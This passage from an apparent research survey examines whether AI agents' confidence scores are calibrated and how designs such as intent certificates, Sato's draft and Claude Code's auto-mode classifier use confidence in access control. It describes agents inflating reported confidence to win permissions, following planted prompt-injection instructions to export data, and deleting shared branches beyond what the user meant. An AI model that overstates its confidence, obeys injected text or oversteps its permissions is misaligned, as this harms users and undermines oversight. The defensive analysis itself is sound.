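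The estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than the ordinary reviews did, although they used less information. With only 100 tasks, the difference could be chance. The 95% interval for Claude is 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, the model's estimated chance of success was 45% beforehand, with a note that it might not find the exact name of a browser setting. The estimate rose to 82% after the model reviewed a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

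Confidence also changed during the work, but the changes did little to show which runs would fail. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% when the work was a quarter done to 17% when it was three quarters done, and it fell almost as much in runs that failed as in runs that succeeded. A system that called a person whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted nearly all of Claude's runs, including successful ones.

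Looking for bugs helped the models in different ways. It lowered Claude's estimates by 16 points for patches that failed and 8 points for patches that worked, which suggests that Claude found real problems, though the difference could be chance. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 12 and 11 points, so it mostly became less confident about all patches. Applying a standard statistical correction to GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews improved calibration much more, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. But this kind of correction doesn't change the ranking, which stayed at 0.58, so the corrected estimates provide little information beyond the average success rate.

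Asking another model for a second opinion is weak protection too. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction about success for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Five sources of doubt

In their survey, Lin and colleagues trace an agent's uncertainty to five sources, illustrated here with examples from the cluster.

| Source | Example on the cluster | Suitable response |
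|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity in the task | "Cancel my job" fits three jobs | Ask the user |
| Missing knowledge | The agent doesn't know whether cancelling erases results | Look it up or hand the task over |
| Tools and surroundings | The list of jobs is out of date | Query again or check another source |
| Accumulated error | The agent copied a wrong job number and has used it since | Go back and make a new plan |
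| Other agents | A second agent repeats the first one's guess as a fact | Weigh the claim by the evidence for it |

Only ambiguity concerns the user's intent directly, though an early misreading can also return later as accumulated error.

Lin and colleagues also propose a way to test confidence over a whole run. After each step, the agent states its confidence in that step and the probability that the entire task will succeed. The evaluator compares this probability with the final result, separately for early and late steps, because too little confidence at the start and too much at the end can cancel out in an average. The evaluator also checks whether the agent's forecast is more accurate than a simple rule based only on how many steps have passed.

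The experiments used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles (with a limit of 6 steps), and ALFWorld, a set of household chores (with a limit of 50 steps). Each gap below is the stated chance of success at a given point in a run minus the actual success rate of the runs still going at that point.

| Model and task | Runs that succeeded | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
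|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 66% | −10 points | +29 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 72% | +25 points | +61 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 51% | −12 points | +42 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 32% | +30 points | +83 points |

All four models were badly overconfident late in the run. Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 forecasts, and the other three models are fairly small, so the direction of the error matters more than the exact numbers. The overconfidence arises partly because successful runs tend to finish early, so most runs still going near the limit are in trouble, and the agents don't lower their forecasts nearly enough. Kaddour and colleagues avoided this effect by checking every run at the same fractions of its length. In their test, Claude's confidence fell so far that it ended up 10 points too low. Late overconfidence therefore isn't universal,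 but it appears in the runs where a monitor would most need a warning.

### How errors build up over many steps

If an agent completes a task only when every step succeeds, and the steps succeed or fail independently, the probability of success is the product of the step probabilities:

$$P(\text{success}) = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_T.$$

If an agent is 0.95 confident in each step, multiplying those confidences gives 0.60 for ten steps and 0.08 for fifty. Small errors in them also compound. If the true probability is 0.90 per step, all ten steps succeed only 35% of the time, so overstating each step by 5 points overstates the whole task by 25. Lin and colleagues saw the same effect in chains of four questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.20 for the agent's confidence in single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product of those confidences.

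Multiplying the steps' confidences can also give the wrong confidence for the whole task even when each one is perfectly calibrated, because steps are seldom independent. Lin and colleagues prove this with an example in which one coin toss decides two steps. The correct confidence for each step is 0.5, so the product is 0.25. But the task succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

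Suppose the agent on the cluster has a 60% chance of having picked the job the user meant, and then carries out five steps on that job without a slip. Each step has a 60% chance of serving the user's purpose. Multiplying those chances gives 8%, but the whole run succeeds 60% of the time because all five steps depend on the same guess. In ALFWorld, errors also tended to occur in the same runs. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gives 49%, while 62% of runs had no error in those steps. A product of step confidences can therefore be too low because errors occur together, or too high because the agent overstates its confidence in each step. A developer needs records of complete runs to tell which.

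Lin and colleagues used ALFWorld's planner, which calculates the shortest route to the goal, to find the first action that took an agent further from the goal. On average, this happened about a third of the way through the run for Qwen and a fifth of the way for Llama. Average confidence in that action was 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama, so a threshold of 0.8 would not have stopped a typical first error. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been. But it completed the task in only 10% of the runs for Qwen and 8% for Llama, because undoing the error had used up the available steps. An agent may therefore fail a task because of a mistake it can fully undo.

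### How length can imitate insight

A score can predict failure well without containing any information about what the agent is doing. On the household tasks, Lin and colleagues' rule based only on the number of elapsed steps had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for the agents' own forecasts. Llama's forecasts were worse than chance (0.5), so a monitor would have worked better without them.

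The step count predicts success well because harder tasks take longer. Qwen averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of chore and succeeded 97% of the time, while it averaged 46 steps on the hardest and succeeded 14% of the time. Any score that falls as a run gets longer will look informative when easy and hard tasks are mixed. One example is the product of step confidences, which had an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen. The effect is stronger if an evaluator uses the run's final length, which is unknown while the agent is working.

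The step count predicted results better than the agents' forecasts did on household chores, but Gemini's forecasts were better on the questions, where nearly all runs were short. The step count is also unlikely to reveal a misread request, since cancelling the wrong job takes as few steps as cancelling the right one.

Correcting the forecasts with past results can improve their calibration without making them better at ranking runs. When Lin and colleagues corrected Llama's forecasts, its calibration error dropped from 0.65 to below 0.001, but the AUROC was 0.50. The corrected forecast had become nearly constant, like the agent that reports 0.67 for every request. On the HotpotQA questions, 25 runs with known results were often enough to improve calibration, but even 200 did not make the corrected forecast rank runs better than the original.

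### Evidence from the whole run

Instead of asking the agent how confident it is, a developer can examine the probabilities that a language model assigns to the tokens it writes. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, calculate 48 features from these probabilities over a whole run. The features include how confidence changes between steps, how much it fluctuates within a step, and how sure the model is at the start and the end. A logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, turns them into a probability of success. A variant that keeps only the most useful features gave these results:

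| Test | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, whole-run features | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, whole-run features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE (very hard exam questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

Calibration improved much more than ranking, especially on the hardest test. Much of the gain on GPQA comes from having past results to learn from, since a standard one-parameter correction of the last step's token probabilities reduced the error there to 0.139. The HLE figure of 0.031 is less precise than it looks, because a language model decided which answers were right, and it agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time.

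The method needs relatively little data. In tests with 100 to 400 runs on SimpleQA, it had lower average error and much steadier results than neural networks trained on the same runs. But it needs access to token probabilities, which not every model provider offers.

Transfer to new tasks was uneven. A model trained on SimpleQA was slightly better calibrated on HotpotQA than one trained on HotpotQA itself (an ECE of 0.070 against 0.082), but on GPQA its ECE was 0.304, three times that of a model trained on GPQA. Zhang and colleagues also moved a model from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, to HLE. It ranked runs as well as a model trained directly on HLE, but the ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.504. An operator who kept the old threshold would have relied on confidence scores that were wrong by about 50 points.

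Zhang and colleagues then trained a general version on seven sets of tasks and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants that was not in its training data. Its ECE was 0.118, better than the 0.142 of a model trained on GAIA, but its AUROC was worse, at 0.647 compared with 0.686. Pooling data from many tasks may therefore help developers who have no results of their own, though an AUROC of 0.65 is weak support for letting an agent act alone.

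*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared three kinds of score across five models on tasks where agents call tools, including customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company.

Scores from token probabilities were the least reliable. For one model on the telephone tasks, averaging a score over all steps gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first step's score gave 0.23. A developer who relied on the first-step score would tend to trust failed runs more than successful ones.

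Asking the model afterwards whether it had succeeded worked better in most settings and needed only one extra call. The AUROC for this method ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 on a general benchmark of tool use and from 0.23 to 0.66 on the airline tasks, although the airline estimates are rough because there were only 50 tasks.

The remaining method runs the task three more times and measures how well the results agree. It produced some of the best scores, up to 0.87 on airline tasks. But the results can also agree because the agent fails in the same way each time. One agreement score fell to 0.34 for a model that completed only 11% of the telephone tasks.

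These scores are also available only after the run has ended, so they can help an operator decide whether to accept a result but cannot stop the agent from deleting a file. Repeating the run is also a problem because, as Lin and colleagues point out, deleting a file or sending a message changes the conditions for the next run. Bouchard and Chauhan recommend rechecking any such score for each model and type of task before relying on it.

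### Training on outcomes

Another repair is to train the agent itself to make better forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. At every step the model states a confidence $c$ that the whole run will succeed. Once the result $Y$ is known (1 for success, 0 for failure), each step earns

$$1 - (c - Y)^2.$$

Under this reward, an agent earns the most on average by stating its true probability of success. For example, if a run has a 30% chance of success, an agent that states 0.3 earns an average of 0.79, while one that states 0.9 earns 0.43.

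Hathidara first trained the model on recorded runs, with about 1,000 steps from each of three environments: ALFWorld, the online shop WebShop, and TextWorld, a set of text-based games. The AUROC for predicting the final result rose in all three:

| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and output length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
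| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

In two of the three environments, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output still did better. But the training did add information beyond these two quantities. After Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that they explain, the trained model scored 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, while the untrained one was close to chance. The formula for the reward made little difference. In WebShop, six versions scored between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training without any reward for confidence.

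In a further experiment, the model learned from its own live attempts at ALFWorld. It made six attempts at each of four tasks per round for 120 rounds, or 2,880 runs in all. The ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without a loss in task success. The AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the version of the reward, compared with a rise of 0.02 for a model trained only to state its confidence in the right format.

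Because the model attempted each task several times, Hathidara could separate two skills that an overall AUROC combines. The trained agent had learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, although it showed some of this ability early in TextWorld runs. Such an agent could help decide which tasks to give to a person, but would be less useful for deciding when to interrupt an attempt.

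Recognising hard tasks would not be enough for an agent to know what its user wants, because two users may type the same request in the same circumstances and want different jobs done.

### How memory turns a guess into a fact

An agent can also become too certain between sessions. Many agents don't keep whole conversations. Products such as mem0 and LangMem use a language model to extract short facts from a conversation and store them. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found that this step can drop the words that show a remark was tentative, so the agent later reads it as a definite statement.

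Kwon tested this with an agent that must grant, deny or escalate requests for access, using notes kept by the products mem0 or LangMem. In a long conversation, somebody mentions that Alice is an administrator. She later loses that role and may only view files. When somebody also mentioned the change in the same conversation, both products updated their notes, and the agent did not wrongly grant any of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, both kept a confident note that Alice had been promoted, and the agent wrongly granted 11 requests with mem0 and 12 with LangMem.

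In another test, Kwon put the false claim in the agent's notes in different wordings. Five models each wrongly granted 81% of the requests, both when the note called Alice an administrator without giving a source and when it cited an official record. When the note said she was "probably" an administrator, they wrongly granted between 0% and 40%. How sure the note sounded evidently affected the agents' decisions more than where the claim came from. These scenarios are small and constructed, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often it does. Kwon recorded only the agents' decisions, and the agents did not state a confidence.

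An agent's notes can make a user's wishes seem more certain than they were, just as they can with facts about clearance. If a user writes "I should probably cancel train-7" and the memory stores "User wants train-7 cancelled", the agent may treat a passing thought as an instruction in a later session. It would be confident in its reading because the notes left out the user's hesitation.

Adding warnings to the notes didn't solve the problem. Some models ignored the label "unverified". An explicit instruction not to trust the memory stopped agents from wrongly granting requests, but they then escalated every request, even when the note was correct. Storing the original wording preserves any doubt it expressed, but doesn't protect against someone who plants a confident lie.

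The agent did better when it could also consult a staff directory. Three models then denied the requests that exceeded Alice's true clearance and granted the legitimate ones, without escalating any. Kwon made sure the directory was correct, so the test doesn't cover a second source that is also out of date. When an agent relies on its memory of what a user wants, the second source would have to be the user herself, so the agent would need to ask her again before acting.

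## Prototypes that feed confidence into access control

The experiments so far give little reason to trust an agent's confidence on its own. Several designers have used it in permission decisions anyway, usually within limits set by fixed rules.

Access control systems used scores long before they involved language models. Traditional systems for classified documents compare a reader's clearance with a document's classification and either grant or refuse access. In *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (2007), Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues proposed a form of *risk-adaptive access control*. Their system estimates the risk of each request as the probability of an unauthorised disclosure multiplied by the damage it would do. It grants access if the risk is below a lower limit, refuses it above an upper limit, and adds safeguards in between. If the estimated risk is low, a reader can therefore read a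 document that the traditional rule would have refused them. The most developed design for agents forbids using a low risk estimate to override a refusal in this way.

### The intent certificate

Zhu and Wang built their prototype on OpenPort, a gateway between agents and an organisation's applications that they had designed earlier with colleagues. OpenPort enforces standing permissions and can hold risky changes as drafts for review. The new part is the *intent certificate*, a short-lived record of what one request justifies. A classifier, which may use fixed rules, a language model or both, interprets the user's message, and the gateway stores the result. For a request to summarise a week's records, a certificate could look like this:

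| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source of the request | A code computed from the user's message, with the user, application and key |
| Permitted kinds of action | Read, summarise |
| Forbidden kinds of action | Create, update, delete, export, administer |
| Limits on resources | Records from 10 to 17 June 2026 |
| Limits on effects | Low risk, no export, no changes |
| Confidence | 0.86 |
| Most permissive outcome | Execute |
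| Lifetime | Five minutes |
| Origin of the interpretation | A hybrid classifier, with its version |

The confidence figure describes the interpretation of the request. It is not the probability that the user authorised a particular action, which the gateway checks separately against the limits. Two cutoffs divide confidence into low, medium and high bands. The gateway works through the following conditions in order:

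| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Standing permissions forbid the action | Deny |
| The request contains conflicting intentions | Deny, or split the request |
| The request has several steps | Issue a separate certificate for each step |
| Confidence is low | Ask the user to clarify |
| The action is high-risk | Require confirmation and a preflight |
| Confidence is medium | Make a draft or run a preflight |
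| Confidence is high and risk is low | Execute within the limits |

A proposed action can have six outcomes: deny, clarify, draft, preflight, confirm and execute. A draft is a proposal stored for somebody to review. A preflight calculates what the action would affect and ties later approval to that exact action, so the agent cannot get approval to delete one record and then delete another.

The gateway checks for high risk before it checks whether an action can run immediately, so a high-risk deletion cannot run at once, however confident the classifier is. The gateway therefore doesn't have to rely on the 0.999 confidence that the threshold formula required before erasing results, a level that hardly any organisation could verify.

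### One request to summarise records

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise this period's records. The agent's key allows it to read and export records, because other tasks need exports. The gateway creates the certificate above and removes the export tool from the agent's tool list. The agent proposes to read the records from 10 to 17 June. The gateway checks the kind of action, the records, the date range and the risk against the certificate. All four fit, so the action runs if 0.86 falls in the high band.

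One of the records contains a planted instruction to export the whole database. The instruction doesn't affect the certificate, because only the user's own message can. If the agent follows the instruction and calls the export tool, the gateway blocks the call. It also blocks an attempt to read a whole year of records, since that exceeds the date limit.

Now suppose the user meant a single day, and the classifier took "this period" to mean the week. The agent reads too much, and every check passes because each one compares the action with the certificate, which is wrong. Only a low confidence figure could have prevented this mistake, by making the gateway ask the user about the period. The prototype therefore depends on calibration mainly to catch low-risk misreadings, which the fixed checks can't detect.

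### Why confidence can only narrow permission

The central rule is that a certificate may take permissions away for the length of a request but never add any. Zhu and Wang achieve this by filtering the tools that standing permissions already allow:

$$\text{Visible tools} = \text{Allowed by standing permissions} \cap \text{Allowed by the certificate}.$$

The intersection can only contain tools within the agent's standing permissions, so a manipulated classifier couldn't give the agent any others, even by reporting a confidence of 1 for every request. The gateway repeats the check when the agent proposes an action, so a call to a tool the agent never saw on the list must pass it too.

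In the cluster example, this rule can stop the agent from using the administrator's token, provided the gateway controls every route to the cluster and ties permissions to the agent's own credential. It doesn't stop the agent from cancelling train-7b instead of train-7, because the user's standing permissions cover both. Zhu and Wang can guarantee that an action stays within the request only if the certificate is also no broader than an independent reference envelope and the gateway doesn't underestimate what a tool will do. They state that neither condition follows from a high confidence score.

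### Tests on synthetic tasks

Zhu and Wang wrote all the test tasks and the certificates that counted as correct. One automatic test used 176 tasks generated from templates, of which 102 were harmless and 74 were attacks or ambiguous requests. With OpenPort alone, all 74 either left an unjustified high-risk tool visible or let an improper action get at least as far as a draft. With correct certificates, none did. But no unsafe action ran to completion in either condition, so the certificates reduced only what the agent could see and propose.

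Producing a correct certificate is harder than enforcing one. In a separate test, three language models each interpreted 55 requests. They identified the kind of action correctly in 73% to 85% of cases, but the exact resources in only 18% to 58%. GPT-OSS-120B did best on both, yet it recommended immediate execution for 86% of the high-risk requests. A single confidence figure for the whole certificate can't show that a model is sure about the action but guessing about the resource, such as which job the user means by "cancel my job".

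The main test sent the models' own certificates and proposed actions through the gateway. Three models each ran 34 tasks three times, for a total of 306 trials. Each model faced 66 attacks or ambiguous requests and 36 harmless requests.

| Model | Unsafe drafts accepted | Unsafe actions completed | Harmless requests that led to a draft | Harmless requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6 (9%) | 0 | 18 (50%) | 0 |
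| GPT-OSS-120B | 16 (24%) | 0 | 9 (25%) | 0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 18 (27%) | 0 | 9 (25%) | 0 |

Zhu and Wang call the unsafe drafts "unsafe accepted authority", meaning that the gateway had accepted a proposal that went beyond the request, although it had not yet been carried out. In 24 of the 40 cases, the agent proposed to create something larger than the user had asked for, as if a request to enter 23.50 had become an entry for 2,350. The certificates either did not limit the amount or limited it too loosely. The other 16 cases came from tests with manipulated tool descriptions that disguised a deletion as the creation of a record.

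The gateway completed no unsafe actions, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because it completed none of the harmless requests either. A third of the harmless requests led to a draft. Most of the others failed because the agent sent a malformed call (67 of 108), and only four ended in a request for clarification.

The sample is also small, since the 198 attacks and ambiguous requests are 22 tasks run nine times each. If each task counts as one independent case, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 12.7% at 95% confidence. Zhu and Wang also didn't run the same models through OpenPort alone, so the test can't show how much the certificates contributed.

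Another 36 trials used 12 tasks. Zhu and Wang call this the external subset, but they wrote the tasks themselves, copying the structure of four established benchmarks, including AgentDojo and ToolEmu. The gateway again completed no unsafe action, but it accepted 5 unsafe drafts in 24 attacks or ambiguous cases. It stopped all six attempts to plant instructions in outside content. All three attempts to inflate an amount were accepted as drafts.

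Zhu and Wang re-scored the recorded trials under stricter rules. Rejecting certificates without adequate limits would have cut the unsafe drafts from 40 to 15. Also translating the models' varying field names into a standard form would have cut them to 0, but the useful drafts would have fallen from 36 to 15. Overriding the models' recommendations about review made no difference, since all 40 unsafe proposals were already drafts. The stricter rules may do worse on new requests, because Zhu and Wang wrote them after studying these failures and ran no new trials.

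### No separate test of the confidence bands

These trials provide almost no evidence about whether the confidence bands work. Zhu and Wang tested the bands separately from the other checks only with 12 invented confidence states, such as an ambiguous request with low confidence or a forbidden action with high confidence. That test checked whether the software applies the routing rules as written, without a classifier interpreting real requests. They report no calibration figures for the classifiers that did interpret real requests.

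Another small test, with 12 tasks, did separate some of the components. Seven of the tasks were attacks or ambiguous, and all 7 ended in an unsafe action when the agent had only a written instruction to behave. Hiding unjustified tools reduced this to 2. Checking each proposed action against the certificate reduced it to 0, even with every tool visible, so there were no unsafe actions left for a confidence band to prevent. No condition removed only the bands.

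The main test includes one recorded example of the bands working as intended. GPT-OSS-120B labelled an ambiguous request "unknown" with a confidence of 0.2, and the system asked for clarification. To show that the bands help in general, researchers would have to run the same requests with the model's real confidence and with a constant score, then compare the numbers of misreadings and needless questions. The prototype's *shadow mode*, which records the gateway's decisions without enforcing them, would make such data easier to collect, but researchers would still have to find out what the users meant.

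### Confidence declared before every action

In Zhu and Wang's design, the gateway's classifier supplies the confidence, while in Sato's draft the agent itself reports it as a number. Version 05 of the draft is dated 30 June 2026 and expires on 30 December 2026. According to its status notice, people should cite such drafts only as work in progress.

Before each action, the agent submits a declaration of its goal, its reasons, its confidence that the action is appropriate and whether it thinks a person should decide. A separate enforcement component signs and logs the declaration before checking the access rules. Simple agents may submit a shorter declaration, which can omit the confidence. The log would help investigators because an agent couldn't change its stated reasons or lower its stated confidence after something went wrong. But the signature proves only that the agent made the declaration.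 Nobody verifies the stated confidence, although the draft labels values of 0.90 or more "verified".

Sato expects agents to inflate their confidence if high numbers bring more freedom. The draft therefore forbids granting elevated permissions based on confidence alone and requires a warning about agents that seem miscalibrated. To identify these agents, the enforcement component divides the number of denials and escalations by the number of declarations with a confidence of 0.80 or more, over at least ten declarations. The default limit for this ratio is 0.40.

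This formula counts all denials, not just those of high-confidence actions, so it doesn't measure what the draft intends. Suppose an agent declares high confidence five times and gets permission each time, and declares low confidence five times and is denied three times. Its confidence has tracked the decisions well, but the ratio is 3/5 = 0.60, which triggers the warning.

Even a corrected ratio would compare confidence with the access rules, not with what the user wanted. An agent that states 0.97 confidence and cancels the wrong job would count as a success if the rules allowed the cancellation, while an agent that understood its user perfectly but lacked permission would count as overconfident.

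The draft also makes it easier for an agent to inflate its reported confidence. A denial must list the declared fields that could have led to approval if their values had been different, and one example mentions a required confidence of 0.75 or above. An agent that reads this can report 0.75 on its next attempt. It has to explain what has changed since the denial, but it writes that explanation itself. The draft contradicts itself here, because another passage forbids guidance that reveals thresholds.

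The draft also includes a less prominent number that is closer to confidence about the user's request. When the enforcement component turns a written prompt into a formal goal, it must report its confidence that the goal reflects the prompt's intent, and it may add warnings about ambiguity. This number at least doesn't come from the agent that benefits from a high value. Sato sets no threshold for it and reports no test of it.

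### Thresholds by impact

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* separates confidence into eight components: the clarity of the request, the context, the data, the model's calibration, the evidence for the chosen tool, the certainty of the policy, checks during execution and how recent the information is. In one example, the request scores 0.96, but the data score 0.86 and the model 0.84. The last two scores are below the warning threshold, which a single average could have hidden, so the system proceeds with a warning.

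In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, the required confidence depends on the impact of the action. An uncertain summary may go ahead with a warning if its effects are reversible, but a money transfer with low confidence must not proceed. A high-impact action may need high confidence, independent verification and human approval. As in the decision rule, a greater loss $L$ calls for more confidence. The paper offers its numbers as illustrations and leaves the method for combining the components to a specification not yet published.

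### Authority from past results

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* gives self-reported confidence no direct influence on authority. Its simulated organisation manages investments, and its policy decides how far to follow an AI's recommendation instead of a validated reference:

$$u_{\text{executed}} = \alpha\, u_{\text{AI}} + (1-\alpha)\, u_{\text{reference}}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, which means ignoring the AI, to 1, which means following it completely. It depends partly on a measure called Belief-at-Risk,

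$$\text{BaR} = H(1+D)\,C,$$

where $H$ is the organisation's uncertainty about market conditions on a scale from 0 to 1, $D$ measures how sharply its beliefs have just changed, and $C$ is the expected loss. Suppose the organisation has steadily given a 90% chance to a calm market and 10% to a crisis, with losses of 1 and 10. Then $H$ is 0.47, $D$ is 0 and $C$ is 1.9, so BaR is 0.89. If new evidence moves the chances to 60% and 40%, $H$ rises to 0.97, $D$ to 0.31 and $C$ to 4.6, and BaR rises to 5.86. Delegating authority to the AI becomes much more costly, however confident the AI claims to be.

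The model records the AI's stated confidence, and a change in that confidence can matter if it alters the organisation's beliefs or its measure of the AI's reliability.

The simulation compared this policy with five others, including a confidence threshold. It scored best on the designer's measure of governance when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler policy that moved quickly towards the reference did better. These results support paying attention to an AI's track record, but they only partly apply to user intent. An investor can follow 30% of a recommendation, but an agent's action, such as cancelling a job, can be all or nothing. Investors also see market outcomes regularly, while a user may never tell the agent that it misunderstood her.

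### Scores or fixed rules

The designs differ on whether an uncertain estimate should influence authorisation at all. Fixed rules have the advantage that an auditor can read them and the same request always gets the same answer. An attacker also can't change their result with persuasive wording, whereas Sato warns that a phrase such as "I am authorized to" in a prompt might raise the system's confidence in its interpretation. In Patil's main benchmark, the exact checks were enough on their own.

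Several designs therefore rely on rules, such as the limits declared in advance in *Bounded Agents*. For agents that operate a computer, Zhu and Wang mention having the operating system enforce policies that depend on the user's intent and the context. Such a policy could permit deleting files when the user wants to free up space but not when she wants a summary. It doesn't need a confidence score, but something still has to identify the user's intent. If a classifier does that and outputs only its best guess, the system can't respond to the classifier's uncertainty.

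The argument for a score is that rules often allow more than the user wants. The user on the cluster is allowed to cancel any of her three jobs, so permission rules can't determine which one she means. A rule could require the agent to ask before every cancellation, but then the agent would ask even when she had typed the job's full name.

Part of the disagreement is about what "deterministic" means. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* calls for deterministic policy decisions, meaning that the same inputs and policy version always give the same result. A rule that executes an action when confidence exceeds 0.9 meets this definition, but its decisions are only as reliable as the confidence score.

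Zhu and Wang's narrowing-only rule is a middle position. A confidence score may determine what an agent does within the permissions it has already been granted, such as whether to act, ask or make a draft, but may not expand those permissions. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* applies a similar rule when one agent delegates to another. Permissions, budgets and time limits may shrink at each step, but only an independent authority may increase them. Sato's draft is looser because it allows high confidence to contribute to an elevated permission, as long as it isn't the only reason.

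The middle position is the most convincing of these, but its protection depends on how broad the original permissions are. If an agent may delete every job in a department, a falsely high score can still lead to the loss of any of them, unless a separate rule for high-risk actions prevents it. An organisation might also grant broader permissions because it expects the certificates to narrow them, and then the score would in effect decide what the agent may do. Standing permissions limit the loss $L$ in the decision rule, so an organisation should keep them narrow enough that it could tolerate the loss if the score were wrong.

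Narrowing can also distort a request. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a job, but the rules allow it only to pause jobs. If the agent pauses the job without telling her, it stays within its permissions but carries out a different instruction from the one she gave. Sato's draft treats such silent reductions as failures. If the system restricts a goal that it derived from a prompt, the draft requires the person to acknowledge the restriction before work begins.

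### Passing a score to another company

Agents increasingly hand work to agents that other companies run, and they could send a confidence score with the task. Bhatia and Neuman argue that a score sent by itself loses its meaning, because the receiving agent isn't told what the score measures or how it was tested.

The example from *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* shows how much a single confidence number can leave out. Its eight components average 0.92, but the lowest is 0.84 and their product is 0.49. Suppose a travel company's agent sends a booking to a hotel's agent with the note "confidence 0.92". The hotel acts on anything above 0.9, so it makes the booking. If the travel company had reported the lowest component, 0.84, the hotel would have stopped to check, although neither number is the probability that the traveller wants this room.

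Even a clearly defined score can be accurate overall but too high for one kind of request. Suppose the travel company gives a score of 0.92 to 1,000 requests and interprets 920 of them correctly, so the score is perfectly calibrated overall. It interprets 860 of the 900 flight requests correctly, but only 60 of the 100 hotel requests. The hotel's agent sees only the hotel requests, so the 0.92 scores it receives are right 60% of the time. The hotel could discover this by comparing the scores with its own records of what guests wanted, but the travel company couldn't see it in its overall figures.

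The company that receives a confidence score also has different stakes from the company that sends it. A travel company that can cancel free of charge may reasonably act on a score that would be too low for a hotel selling a non-refundable room. The travel company should therefore pass on the evidence behind its score and let the hotel apply its own threshold.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* would preserve more of that evidence. Its confidence records keep the separate components and the reasons for the decision, and software that translates between two systems must reject a request if it can't carry over a mandatory constraint. Zhu and Wang's certificates avoid the problem more strictly, because each one works with only one key. A second company's agent would need a new certificate, and so a new interpretation of the request.

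Limits are easier for another company to use than confidence scores. The hotel's agent can check "one room, two nights, no more than 300" without knowing anything about the travel company's classifier. But if the travel company misunderstood the traveller, the limits will reflect that misunderstanding, and the hotel may not be able to ask her directly. If it can't, its agent has to send the question back to the travel company's agent, which can ask her.

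## Permission checks in use

Two commercial programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can now have a second model decide whether to allow an action, instead of asking the user. Neither published design includes a calibrated probability that the user authorised the action. The companies report how often a model judges authorisation correctly, and Anthropic has also explained where its model goes wrong.

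Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a mode, initially a research preview, in which a classifier makes most of these decisions. Anthropic published the design and the first error rates in March 2026.

### What the classifier sees

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches. It also allows edits to files inside the user's project, because they can review and undo those with version control, which records earlier versions of code. The classifier judges the rest, including commands to the operating system, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. Users can also grant standing permissions, but auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let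 the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action by claiming, for instance, that the user had implicitly agreed to it. Anthropic also removes tool outputs, because a web page or file could contain planted instructions. The classifier did worse on cases of overreach when both were left in. When it was given only the tool calls, its miss rate was lowest, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

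On the cluster, the classifier's input would include the words "cancel my job" and the command to delete train-7, but not the list of jobs the agent chose from. Without that list, which had two other candidates, the classifier couldn't give train-7 a probability of 0.6. It could detect only that the user never named train-7, but that is enough to block the deletion under Anthropic's rules.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs without a second check. If it blocks the action, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and either confirms or reverses the block.

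### How it reads consent

The classifier first compares the action with more than twenty block rules, which cover irreversible destruction, weakened security, untrusted code or destinations, and interference with things that belong to other people. It then looks for exceptions, such as installing a package the project already lists, and considers whether the user authorised the action.

The user authorises actions through her messages, and anything the agent chooses by itself is unauthorised until she says otherwise. The classifier should treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not as an instruction to fix it.

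In one incident in Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a program's code, which can be stored on the user's own computer or on a server she shares with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic designed auto mode to block this, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on her own computer.

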